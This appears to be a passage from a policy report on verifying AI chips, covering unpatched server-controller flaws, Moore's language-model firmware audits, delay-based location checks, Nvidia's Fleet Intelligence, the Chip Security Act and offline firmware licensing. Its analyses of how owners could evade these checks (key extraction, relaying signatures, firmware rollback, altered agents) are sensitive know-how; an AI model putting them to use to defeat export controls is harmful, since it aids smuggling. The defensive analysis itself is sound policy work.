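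Fixes for known flaws do not always reach server management controllers. The Hacker News' *Intel and Lenovo BMCs Contain Unpatched Lighttpd Server Flaw* (2024) reported a flaw in Lighttpd, a small web server that many controllers use. Lighttpd's developers had fixed the flaw in August 2018 without assigning it a CVE number. AMI's developers missed the fix, and the flaw was still in Intel and Lenovo products more than five years later. Other weaknesses have no fix. IPMI, a common protocol for managing servers, requires a controller to send data derived from a user's password before that user has logged in, which lets an attacker guess the password offline. Security researchers published this in 2013, and in 2026 Moore found that 59 per cent of the internet-connected devices that answered IPMI requests still sent this data before login.

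A simple model shows how the delay and the rate of discovery combine. If serious flaws in a server become public at a rate of r a year, and the server takes L years on average to receive each repair, then the average number of known but unrepaired flaws is

r × L.

Supermicro had at least four high-rated controller flaws between January and July 2026, though not every flaw affects every board. If flaws arrive at random at a rate r, and each repair takes a time L to arrive, a server has at least one known, unrepaired flaw for a share 1 − e^(−rL) of the time. Suppose four flaws a year affect a given server and each repair takes three months to arrive. The server then has one unrepaired flaw on average and is exposed 63 per cent of the time. If the rate triples, it has three on average and is exposed 95 per cent of the time. The operator would have to cut the delay to one month to bring exposure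 back down to 63 per cent.

Patching works only if the operator wants the patches. An owner who never installs them can keep exploiting each published flaw unless a verifier rejects the unpatched machine.

### AI-driven discovery

AI is already speeding up the discovery of flaws. Moore, who founded the security company runZero, used language models to audit 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. The models processed 38 billion tokens (units of text) in one month. They took the firmware apart, translated it into readable code, proposed flaws and tried to refute them. The candidates that survived were tested in emulators and, in some cases, on nine physical servers. The audits produced 620 leads, and Moore counted 123 confirmed findings, including nine of critical severity and 14 of high severity. These numbers are not directly comparable with the 18 flaws that Nvidia's team had found in a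 single firmware package three years earlier, but few human teams could have covered 40 vendors.

Among about 130,000 devices inside corporate networks, nearly all of them management controllers, the discoveries raised the share that Moore classed as trivially exploitable without a password from 8.3 to 29.2 per cent. The flaws existed before they were discovered, and a government with similar tools might have found them earlier and told nobody.

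Moore says the main burden is triage, or deciding which leads are real. He kept write-ups of 396 failed experiments. When he gave eight models the same piece of HPE code, all eight reported the same six of the 12 weaknesses he tracked, but two others were each reported by only one model. A defender who runs a single model would miss some flaws that an attacker with several might find.

Attackers also have less to do. Moore used half of his tokens to measure how common the flaws were across the internet, a step that an attacker interested in one server model could skip. Developing exploits took 6 per cent. In the cost formula for attacks on chips, AI therefore lowers F, the one-time cost of finding an attack. The defender has to confirm the flaw, write a repair that does not fail as Supermicro's did, test it on every product and persuade owners to install it. By August, Moore had drafted 35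 advisories for eight vendors, although the confirmed findings covered 31 vendors.

Moore's results are less alarming for the deeper layers. Most of the 123 findings require a login, and he found it much harder to get from full rights on a controller to its firmware, and harder still to get from the firmware into the server. His audit covered management devices, so it is weak evidence of how well the same methods would work against the firmware inside a GPU.

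Regulators could use the tools too. For 33 of the 40 vendors, standard software unpacked a complete file system from at least one product without secret keys. A government could unpack the firmware of controllers in a declared data centre in the same way, without asking the makers for source code. But auditing a published firmware file helps inspectors assess a particular server only if they can confirm that the server runs that file. Where the controller reports its own version, compromised firmware could falsify the report, so inspectors would have to read the storage chip directly or replace its contents themselves.

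## Location checks: Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

Compromised firmware can report a false version number, but it cannot make a signal travel faster than light. Delay-based location checks depend on that limit. A server at a known place, which designers call a landmark, sends the chip a nonce. The chip signs the nonce and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. If the round trip takes time t and signals travel at speed v, then

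distance ≤ v × t / 2.

The division by two accounts for the round trip. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. A reply that takes 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 km if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, or within about 1,000 km if it went through fibre. A cautious verifier uses the larger figure, because the owner might send traffic over a microwave link, where signals travel at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

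### What a quick reply proves

The reply time gives only a maximum distance to the chip, because busy networks, indirect cables and the time the chip takes to sign all add delay. A slow reply might come from a chip in the next building, but a quick reply cannot come from a distant one. An owner can therefore make a chip look farther away than it is, but not nearer.

Enforcing an export control requires a landmark close enough to the chip for a quick reply to rule out the forbidden country. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 1,900 km from the Chinese island of Hainan, so a reply to a landmark in Kuala Lumpur within 12 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in China. Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a reply to a landmark in Hanoi would have to arrive within 0.9 milliseconds. A reply that takes more than about 133 milliseconds cannot rule out any location, because the bound then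 exceeds 20,000 km, the greatest distance between two places on Earth.

Signing time matters most near borders, since each millisecond the chip spends signing adds 150 km to the bound. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but an owner who found a way to sign faster could then make the chip seem closer than it is. If the chip instead returned the nonce at once and signed it afterwards, a small relay beside the landmark could return the nonce while the real chip signed it from another country. For the check to work against a dishonest owner, the signature itself has to arrive within the timed interval.

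Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light travels that distance and back in about a fifth of a millisecond. Export controls usually require knowing only which country a chip is in, so 20 miles is precise enough for most places. A treaty that allowed chips only in declared buildings would need a more precise check, because this one cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

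Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company could rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and the GPU would pass every check.

### What the checks would cost

Satellite positioning, the more obvious way to locate a device, works badly in data centres. Its signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

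*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared several methods and judged delay-based checks the most promising. It found that chip companies could probably add them in the near future with software alone, and that a system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. It recommends starting with the chips that smugglers are most likely to divert, and combining the checks with a central chip registry.

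Transformer also attributes a more detailed estimate to IAPS, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers near the world's major data centres at roughly $25,000 a year each. That would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, more than the paper's total of under $1 million. The estimates would be consistent if $25,000 were the annual cost of the whole network, or if the system used existing servers. The lower total is plausible because a demonstration with H100s used Google's cloud servers as landmarks.

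Even the highest figure is small compared with the trade the checks are meant to stop. The Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips secretly reached China in three months, according to Transformer. A year of the most expensive landmark network would cost little more than 1 per cent of that.

IAPS also estimated that deployment could take as little as six months. The H100 already has the main component needed, a unique key with which it signs its reports. A rule that relies on such keys is easy to introduce because millions of chips already contain them, but the keys' protection dates from when Nvidia designed the chip.

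### Misusing a key and stealing it

Suppose an attacker controls the firmware of a chip in Shenzhen and wants the chip to pass for one in Kuala Lumpur, about 2,500 km away. If the firmware can request signatures but cannot read the key, every nonce must travel to Shenzhen and every signature must travel back. The round trip takes about 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light, so a landmark near Kuala Lumpur that accepts only replies within 12 milliseconds will reject the signature. The attacker cannot prepare the signature in advance because the nonce is random.

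An attacker who extracts the key can copy it to an ordinary computer beside the landmark. That computer then answers in a fraction of a millisecond while the chip runs in Shenzhen. The equation still holds, but it now limits the location of the copied key rather than the chip. One computer could answer for thousands of chips if the attacker had extracted a key from each.

The way the H100 derives its keys creates a case between these two. Each firmware release has its own attestation key, so an attacker who stole only one of these keys could answer the verifier from anywhere, but only while claiming to run the matching release, and only until the verifier stopped accepting that release.

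| What the attacker has | Where a valid reply can come from | What stops the deception |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware that can request signatures but not read the key | Only the chip's true position | The delay bound itself |
| The attestation key for one firmware release | Anywhere | Refusing that release |
| The fused secret or the identity key | Anywhere | Revoking the chip's certificate, once someone discovers the theft |

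A published vulnerability may not make clear whether an attacker could extract the key or only misuse it. A bug in the GSP's resource manager would allow only misuse if the key is confined to a separate engine. Outsiders do not know for certain which engine holds the key, so a regulator would have to ask Nvidia whether a given flaw exposed it.

Extracting keys in a laboratory would also cost more than extracting them through a firmware flaw. On the earlier illustrative figures, laboratory extraction from 10,000 chips would add 18 to 48 per cent to the price of each chip, depending on how many chips the work ruined. A smuggler with a rich customer might pay that. If a firmware flaw let a script extract the keys, the added cost would fall below 2 per cent, and the location check would hardly slow smuggling.

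A smuggler can also stop a chip from responding to location checks. Many smuggled chips pass through shell companies that disappear after the sale, as Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer, so there may be nobody left to punish. But the seller would still know to stop shipping chips to that buyer. Suppose the smuggler in CNAS's example, who moved 2,400 chips through Malaysia, had received them in six monthly batches of 400. If the first batch had stopped responding before the second shipped, the smuggler would have received 400 chips instead of 2,400.

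This benefit depends on treating a missing report as a failed check. Chips also stop reporting when they break, lose their network connection or go into storage. If 2 per cent of a 10,000-chip fleet failed each year, an honest owner would have to account for 200 missing chips, so a dishonest owner could pass off a small diversion as ordinary failures. Requiring owners to present broken chips for inspection would make this harder, though it would involve some site visits.

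The landmarks need protection too. An attacker who secretly moved a landmark from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen could make chips in Shenzhen appear to be in Kuala Lumpur. Landmarks can time one another's responses, which would reveal the move unless the attacker had also copied the moved landmark's key.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, free monitoring software for operators of large numbers of data-centre GPUs, already does part of this job. When Nvidia announced it in December 2025, the company stressed that the service was optional and that customers would install it themselves. Partly in response to suspicion in China, Nvidia also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in 2026.

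Fleet Intelligence's main component is an agent, a small program that runs on each server's operating system and sends Nvidia's cloud service readings on the GPUs, server and network, including temperature, power use and errors. Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, so it cannot change the server's configuration. Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that customers can check what it collects. Because the agent only sends readings, it could not stop a smuggled chip from working.

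The service also runs an integrity check every day, or whenever the operator asks for one. The agent collects signed measurements from the GPU and sends them to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which compares them with Nvidia's reference measurements and returns a pass or fail. The comparison runs on Nvidia's computers, so the owner cannot alter the result there, but the regulator has to trust Nvidia.

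Nvidia supports this check on its Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin GPUs, but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's installation guide for the agent, *RPM Installation*, confirms that Hopper GPUs can use the service only without attestation. The check therefore leaves out chips that smugglers have already traded. Transformer cites a New York Times report of vendors openly selling H100s in a Shenzhen market.

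The limit may come from the product rather than the chip. The H100 can sign reports in its protected mode, and the demonstration that Transformer described used this ability to check the chip's location. According to the installation guide, Fleet Intelligence's attestation applies to machines in ordinary mode. Extending the check to Hopper chips might therefore require owners to turn on protected mode, which also needs a suitable CPU.

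According to Nvidia's technical description, operators can view their GPUs by "compute zones", groups of servers enrolled in the same physical or cloud location. The description does not include a way to confirm that a server is in the location its operator enrolled it under. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the service estimates location by combining the agent's readings with communication delay.

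An owner could fake a GPU's location if Nvidia measured the delay only to the agent. The owner could run the agent on a computer in Malaysia and forward its requests to a Blackwell GPU in China. The GPU would appear to be in Malaysia, and it would pass the daily integrity check because its firmware is genuine. TEE.fail used similar forwarding to present a GPU in one computer as part of another. A nearby landmark that timed the GPU's signature would reveal the forwarding, but Nvidia has not disclosed whether Fleet Intelligence does this.

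### What an agent without attestation adds

On a Hopper server, the agent has no signed measurements to send. The owner controls the operating system and can read the agent's source code, so they could change the agent to report GPUs that are somewhere else. The delay then limits only the possible location of the computer that sent the data, which may not contain a GPU.

The agent still helps against less determined opponents. If a reseller or an employee removed GPUs without the operator's knowledge, unfalsified readings would show them missing. The agent also makes deception more work. CNAS's smuggler had to fool the inspectors only once, but with an agent in place would also have to invent plausible temperatures, power readings and errors for 2,400 absent GPUs every day. Inspectors could compare those readings with the building's electricity use.

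Altered software is also good evidence of intent. A buyer whose chips have disappeared might blame a thief, but could hardly blame a thief for months of false readings. A company with a reputation or a licence to lose would take the risk of being caught seriously. The risk would matter less to a shell company set up for one order, and least to a state that protects the smuggler.

Attestation would stop the owner from reporting a nonexistent Blackwell GPU or borrowing another GPU's identity, unless the owner had extracted a key. The verifier still needs a timed signature or a visit to establish where the GPU is.

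### A condition for overseas cloud companies

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States, which specialise in renting out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also continue to check chips at customers' sites after delivery.

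The announcement came while Nvidia was under pressure. On 16 November BIS had announced new rules on remote access to chips in other countries, and Congress was preparing to question Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In 2025 Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, three days after the announcement, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

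Nvidia may have started with a narrower version. At the start of November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a report that cloud companies in the region had to join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners.

Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia has not given a start date for the new requirement, listed the GPU generations it covers, or described what happens to a company that refuses. Nvidia also has not said whether BIS will see the data outside an audit. If the requirement covers Hopper GPUs, their operators will be running the unattested version of the tool.

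Nvidia reports that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but does not say how many are in use in total. Its own cloud service runs hundreds of thousands, so the tool probably reaches a small share of the world's AI chips.

The focus on neoclouds also leaves other routes open. A smuggler can pose as an ordinary business that wants GPUs for its own use, or buy from a reseller, as in CNAS's Malaysian case. BIS's new rules partly address this by requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia, worried that the extra checks would slow down honest buyers, but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval.

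That response supports the bargain CNAS proposed in 2024, in which buyers accept monitoring in return for easier access to chips. It works best on companies that plan to buy again.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Nvidia can drop or change its own requirement, but the Chip Security Act would put a version of it into law. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026 with significant bipartisan support.

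*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill at length. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the quoted text is clear on the main points. The bill would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. Commerce would choose the mechanism, which could use software, firmware, hardware or physical security. Periodic inspections and inventories at the buyer's site would qualify. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the bill becomes law.

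Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a choice between site inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chips. Here, an attestation is a declaration by the company, not a report signed by a chip.

These options would fail in different ways. An attacker can defeat a signed location signal by extracting a key and unattested software by altering the agent, while a company can make a false declaration without any technical skill. An inspection does not depend on the chip's firmware, but Rehman worries about the word "periodic" because owners can move evidence before a visit they expect. Commerce could avoid that problem by choosing unannounced visits.

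The Chip Security Act limits the required mechanism to techniques that are already feasible, which could favour Fleet Intelligence because it already exists. Commerce might accept an unattested agent as that mechanism if it judged the agent reliable enough.

The committee's version gives Commerce more time than the original bill did.

| Step | Original bill, May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Latest date if the bill becomes law in December 2026 |
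|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Issue a rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | One year | December 2027 |
| Assess stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | December 2028 |
| Require the stronger mechanisms | Commerce must do so if it finds them appropriate | Commerce may do so within two years of the assessment | December 2030 |

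The reporting rule is more valuable than it looks because a chip that stopped responding would count as a problem. The rule would require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination, and whenever someone tries to disable or "spoof" a mechanism. But it must allow reasonable time for repairs, which a smuggler could use to move the chips. IAPS estimates that chip companies could have location checks running in six months, well before the one-year deadline.

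Another provision allows but does not require Commerce to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Without such a record, a verifier would not know which chips should respond to a location check, or from where. IAPS recommends a central registry, which would meet the same need.

### Whether the industry can do it

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other groups in asking the House committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" tracking requirements and to study their feasibility first. In March 2026 the association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

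Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in November. According to Newsroom America, he told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked about it. A sponsor's memory of a private conversation is weak evidence, but Nvidia decided two and a half weeks later to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory, which makes his account easier to believe.

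The strongest part of the association's objection is the word "untested". The industry can readily time a signed reply, and the H100 demonstration supports that. However, neither the demonstration nor Foster's account shows whether the signing key would stay secret from an owner with a laboratory. The bill's two-year assessment of stronger mechanisms could examine this, but the basic mechanism should already be in use by then.

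### The defence bill

The Act's sponsors hope to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add it to their version along with two other bills (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Tech*, 2026). The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict the equipment for making them. Beijing objected (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

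On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval the package needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills. Negotiators had not yet released the final text, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Faisal writes that it requires "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that negotiators have kept the choice of mechanisms. The deadlines could still differ from those in the committee's version, as negotiators have changed parts of the other two bills.

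Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would go further by requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. A system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A smuggled chip that never responded to a location check would keep working under the Chip Security Act, but Foster's plan would also require it to have a valid licence.

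## Offline licensing delivered as a firmware update

Representative Foster's planned bill would need chips that can check a licence on their own. In 2024 James Petrie published a design that would add this ability to existing AI chips through a firmware update. The regulator signs a small file for each chip, the owner copies it to the chip, and the chip stops once it has done the amount of work the file allows. None of this requires a network connection.

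### How a chip checks its licence

Each licence contains the ID of the chip it is for, an ID number of its own, an allowance measured in clock cycles, and the regulator's signature. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. A GPU running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in

10^15 / (1.7 × 10^9) ≈ 588,000 seconds,

or a little under seven days. The chip handles the licence as follows:

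1. The chip completes secure boot, so it runs only firmware that the chip maker has signed.
2. The firmware looks for a licence in non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off.
3. It checks that the device ID matches the chip, that the licence ID is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
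4. If no licence passes, the chip reports this and does no computing until the owner supplies a valid one.
5. If a licence passes, the chip records its ID as used and then adds the allowance to a meter.
6. The meter falls as the chip works. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The chip records the licence before it adds the allowance, so an owner who cuts the power between the two steps loses the licence without getting the allowance.

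Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long the chip has been running. This measure is precise enough for a rule that only switches a chip on or off.

In Petrie's simplest version, the chip loses its remaining allowance whenever it is switched off. A restart at a random moment would waste half a licence on average, which is more than three days of computing under the example licence. A regulator would therefore have to issue spare licences to honest owners, who could save the ones they did not need.

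### The hardware it needs

Petrie lists five security features and rates two of them as highly important. The public evidence that the H100 has them is uneven.

| Feature | Why the design needs it | Importance | Public evidence for the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware verification and rollback protection | To block altered firmware and old releases with no licence check | High | Nvidia's brief for the H100 NVL card lists both |
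| Non-volatile memory that the owner cannot easily change | To record used licences and hold the device ID | High, unless the chip requests a new licence at every start | Rollback protection implies that some exists; the free space is unknown |
| Attestation of the minimum firmware version and of licence use | To show the regulator that the chip has been updated and is using up its licences | Medium | The chip attests to the firmware it loaded |
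| Several usage meters | To expose tampering with one of them | Medium | The chip has counters for operations, data transfer and power |
| Tamper evidence or tamper-proofing | To reveal or defeat physical attacks | Medium | The FIPS validation covers visible evidence of tampering |

The evidence for rollback protection, the most important feature, is narrow. Nvidia's brief describes one version of the H100 and credits the protection to an external security chip, which checks the firmware stored on the card. The GSP's firmware comes from the driver instead. If Nvidia put the licence check there, that firmware would need rollback protection too, and the passage that Petrie quotes does not mention any.

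In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged the H100's rollback protection probably not secure enough for a treaty and thought that new chips might be necessary.

### A year on paper

Petrie's one-year estimate included three months for a firmware-only proof of concept and six for a more robust version. A version with stronger hardware would take two to four years. Petrie called the development estimate rough because chip makers do not publish design details.

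Scher and Thiergart estimated that firmware licences on current chips would take one to three years, even with political will comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They had low confidence in most of their estimates. Both forecasts also depend on the chip maker's cooperation. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that secure boot would reject a licence check that an outside team added on its own.

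More than two years after Petrie's paper, no chip maker has announced such firmware and no government requires it. Intel On Demand is the nearest commercial product, but it does not enforce a public rule. Any such licence depends on on-chip metering, which Ansari rated in April 2026 as still requiring research and development, a grade for ideas that lack working prototypes. According to Newsroom America, the private assurance from Nvidia that Foster described to reporters concerned location tracking, not licences.

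Congress has moved away from the idea. The original Senate version of the Chip Security Act (U.S. Congress) required location verification and told the Commerce and Defense departments to study ways of modifying the functionality of chips. Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered a later version in June 2026, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Under that version, nothing directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A licence that halts the chip fits this description, though the wording would not forbid Commerce from using other powers to require one.

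Chip makers also have little reason to volunteer. CNAS proposed that the Commerce Department promise them access to export markets in advance if they built specified security features. Huizenga's text is a weaker version of this bargain. It would require Commerce to report on possible changes to export rules for chips with security mechanisms, but Commerce could meet the requirement with mechanisms that only track a chip.

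### Three ways around the firmware

The most direct attack is to load altered firmware that has no licence check. Petrie relies on secure boot to prevent this, which assumes that the signing key stays secret and that the signature check is sound and covers every stage of start-up. EntrySign exploited an unsound check on AMD's processors, and the Supermicro flaws left part of start-up unchecked on server controllers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* adds that the chip needs protection against voltage disturbances, which can make a false signature pass.

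An owner might instead return to genuine firmware from before the licence check existed. The manufacturer's signature on it is valid, so secure boot does not help. Rollback protection does. If v is the release's version number and r is the number stored on the chip, the chip loads the release only if

v > r.

Suppose release 10 is the first with a licence check and a chip already in use has r = 7. Releases 8 and 9 will still load, and neither checks for a licence. Installing release 10 stops the owner from going back to them only if it also raises r to 9. Petrie therefore wants owners to raise r when they first install the new firmware, and manufacturers to raise it on new chips before selling them. The regulator should then confirm the change through attestation, and if the chip's reports do not include r, the manufacturer would have to add it. The defence assumes that the owner cannot reset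 r and that the regulator receives an accurate report of it.

The remaining attack exploits a mistake in the licensing firmware. If release 10 has a flaw that lets an owner skip the licence check, and release 11 repairs it, any chip with r = 9 can keep running release 10 indefinitely. Petrie proposes testing each release thoroughly, repairing any flaw, and telling owners to install the repair and raise r, here to 10. Nvidia left out the last step when it repaired the mining limiter in 2022, so miners could undo the repair.

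Unlike location checks, licensing lets the regulator press for updates, by refusing new licences to any chip that has not shown that r = 10. An owner who has not exploited the flaw must then update, or the chip will stop when its licences run out, within about a week if it holds only one licence of Petrie's example size. The refusal has no effect on an owner who has already used the flaw to remove the licence check. The method therefore protects the fleet from a flaw only if most owners hear about the repair before they obtain a working attack, or do not want to use one.

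### Chips already sold

A chip without the licensing firmware does not check for a licence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites estimates that Nvidia shipped 0.5 million H100s in 2023 and between 1.5 and 2 million in 2024. Even if Nvidia had begun work when Petrie's paper appeared and met the 12-month estimate, these 2 to 2.5 million H100s would already have shipped without a licence check.

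O'Gara and colleagues treat this growing stock as a reason to prefer mechanisms that manufacturers can add to existing chips. If sales doubled every year and a rule covered only new chips, a year's delay would double the number of chips outside the rule. With the same growth, covered chips would make up half of all chips ever sold one year after the rule took effect, and three-quarters after two. Even so, a clandestine project that needed 10,000 chips could draw them all from the old stock.

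Petrie suggests several ways to get owners to update. Governments could require it by law. Where they cannot, the Commerce Department could make the update a condition of keeping "presumption of approval" status, under which it normally grants a buyer's export licences. Manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Owners would then use attestation to show that they had installed the firmware and raised the minimum version.

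Different measures motivate different owners. A cloud company that plans to buy the next generation of chips would value its approval status, while a business with a single cluster might care more about its warranty. A smuggler has no approval status or warranty to lose, and the exporting country's laws may not be enforceable where the chips are. Petrie's incentives are therefore weakest for chips that have already been diverted, although an updated chip would soon stop working if it were stolen.

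Attestation is also harder to use on chips already in use than the proposal implies, because H100 owners might first have to turn on protected mode. A regulator might have to accept an owner's word that an older server had been updated, or send an inspector to check.

There is little precedent for imposing such a restriction after sale. Nvidia's mining limiter did not apply to cards already sold, and Huizenga's text excludes chips inside the United States.

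### Who holds the regulator's key

Anyone with the regulator's secret key could issue licences to themselves. Petrie suggests requiring signatures on each licence from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds, which would protect against the theft of one key. The required fraction also determines how many regulators it takes to shut chips down by refusing to sign.

| Signing rule | Keys a thief needs to forge a licence | Regulators who must refuse in order to block one |
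|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 1 | 1 |
| All of three | 3 | 1 |
| Any two of three | 2 | 2 |
| Any six of nine | 6 | 4 |

If the United States and China both had to sign, forgery would be hard, but either could halt the other's data centres by refusing to sign. With a third signatory and a two-of-three rule, neither could do so alone, but the third would decide every dispute between them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes an arrangement in which a country approves its own licences, and the other side can see them but cannot veto them. The country would approve licences using a small set of its chips known to the other side, which would monitor all communication with those chips. A hidden data centre could then obtain licences only through a monitored channel. The country would need backup approval chips in secure places, because sabotage of the first set could leave it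 without licences.

The licensing key is more exposed than a firmware key. A manufacturer signs firmware a few times a year and can keep the key offline in between. A regulator issuing weekly licences for 100,000 chips would need 5.2 million signatures a year. Licences with larger allowances would require fewer signatures, but they would also delay the effect of refusing a new one.

The consequences of a stolen private key depend on where the chip stores the matching public key. In Petrie's design, the public key is part of the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace it with an update, though the thief will not install it. O'Gara and colleagues propose storing the public key in memory that nobody can modify. This would prevent an attacker from using forged firmware to substitute their own key, but it would also prevent the regulator from replacing the public key if the private key were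 stolen.

Petrie would not let chip makers decide who gets a licence, because they might avoid refusing customers for fear of bad publicity. Chip makers could still deliver the licences through their existing servers. For a disconnected data centre, the owner could send a list of device IDs by email or through a website, and Scher and Thiergart note that the licences could be sent back on a physical drive.

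Having several regulators does not protect against Nvidia signing firmware that omits the licence check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* raises the possibility of revoking the manufacturer's key and giving a verifier the power to approve firmware instead. The verifier would then also be responsible for every urgent security patch.

### Saved licences

An owner can also save up licences in case the regulator later refuses to issue more. Suppose that each chip in a cluster receives enough licences to run continuously but is switched off 40 per cent of the time. After a year, each chip will have about 21 weeks of unused allowance if none is wasted on restarts. If the regulator then stopped issuing licences in an emergency, the cluster could run at full speed for 21 weeks.

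The device ID prevents the owner from pooling saved licences on a few chips, but it does not shorten the delay. Petrie proposes that regulators require a chip to attest that it has used its previous licences before they issue more. This would limit the stockpile to the latest batch. It would also make licensing depend on the attestation key, since an owner who extracted that key could report saved licences as used.

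Scher and Thiergart mention an expiry date as a possible part of a licence, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner could not set back. Petrie's 2025 hardware design ties each licence to a nonce that the chip has just generated, so an owner cannot stockpile licences.

### Starting with imperfect firmware

Petrie argues for starting early partly because a firmware version and a later hardware version could use the same licences, laws and approval procedures, so regulators could build the system while engineers improved the chips. The firmware would meanwhile make theft and smuggling harder. CNAS likewise proposed early firmware licences as an extra precaution for exports already planned to places with a high risk of diversion, and wanted the government to fund attempts to break the mechanisms before relying on them elsewhere. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025),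 which presents licensing as a "pause button" for AI development, accepts the same trade-off, in which firmware could arrive soon but might not withstand well-resourced attackers, while protected hardware would take longer.

The opposing argument is that nobody knows how weak the first version would be. Scher and Thiergart consider firmware licences on current chips very unlikely to be secure against states. Security academics interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* said that hardware companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. The paper estimates that if the flaws were in the hardware, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

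Part of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about the opponent. Petrie is mainly concerned with cheap attacks that scale, whereas Scher and Thiergart are judging whether a treaty could rely on firmware licences. Scher and Thiergart think security cameras and other tamper detection might make the licences effective, but only in data centres that inspectors can enter.

The government's response to its added confidence matters more. Suppose that smugglers divert 10,000 chips a year and that flawed firmware licences stop half of them. If the export rules stay the same, the licences keep 5,000 chips from prohibited buyers. But if the licences reassure the government enough that it also allows the sale of 100,000 chips to customers it used to refuse, and the licence fails on only one in ten of those, the buyers gain 10,000 unrestricted chips, twice as many as the licences stopped.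 A flaw in a shared firmware release could unlock far more than one in ten, because the same attack would work on every chip that accepts the release.

Petrie's incentive for chip makers is this kind of relaxation, which would let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. It would be safer to require the licensing firmware first on chips that the government would have allowed abroad anyway, and to relax controls only after outsiders had tried to break the firmware. Petrie recommends independent auditors and rewards for people who report flaws, and suggests that governments could relax controls if no significant flaws were found. However, a reward programme that finds no flaws is poor evidence that no state has found one, since a government would gain more by keeping a flaw secret than by reporting it.

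Such a government could also hide its success by continuing to request licences on the usual schedule. The regulator would notice if requests for 10,000 chips stopped, but otherwise its records would show those chips in normal use.

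## Trusted time and usage counting on a chip its owner controls

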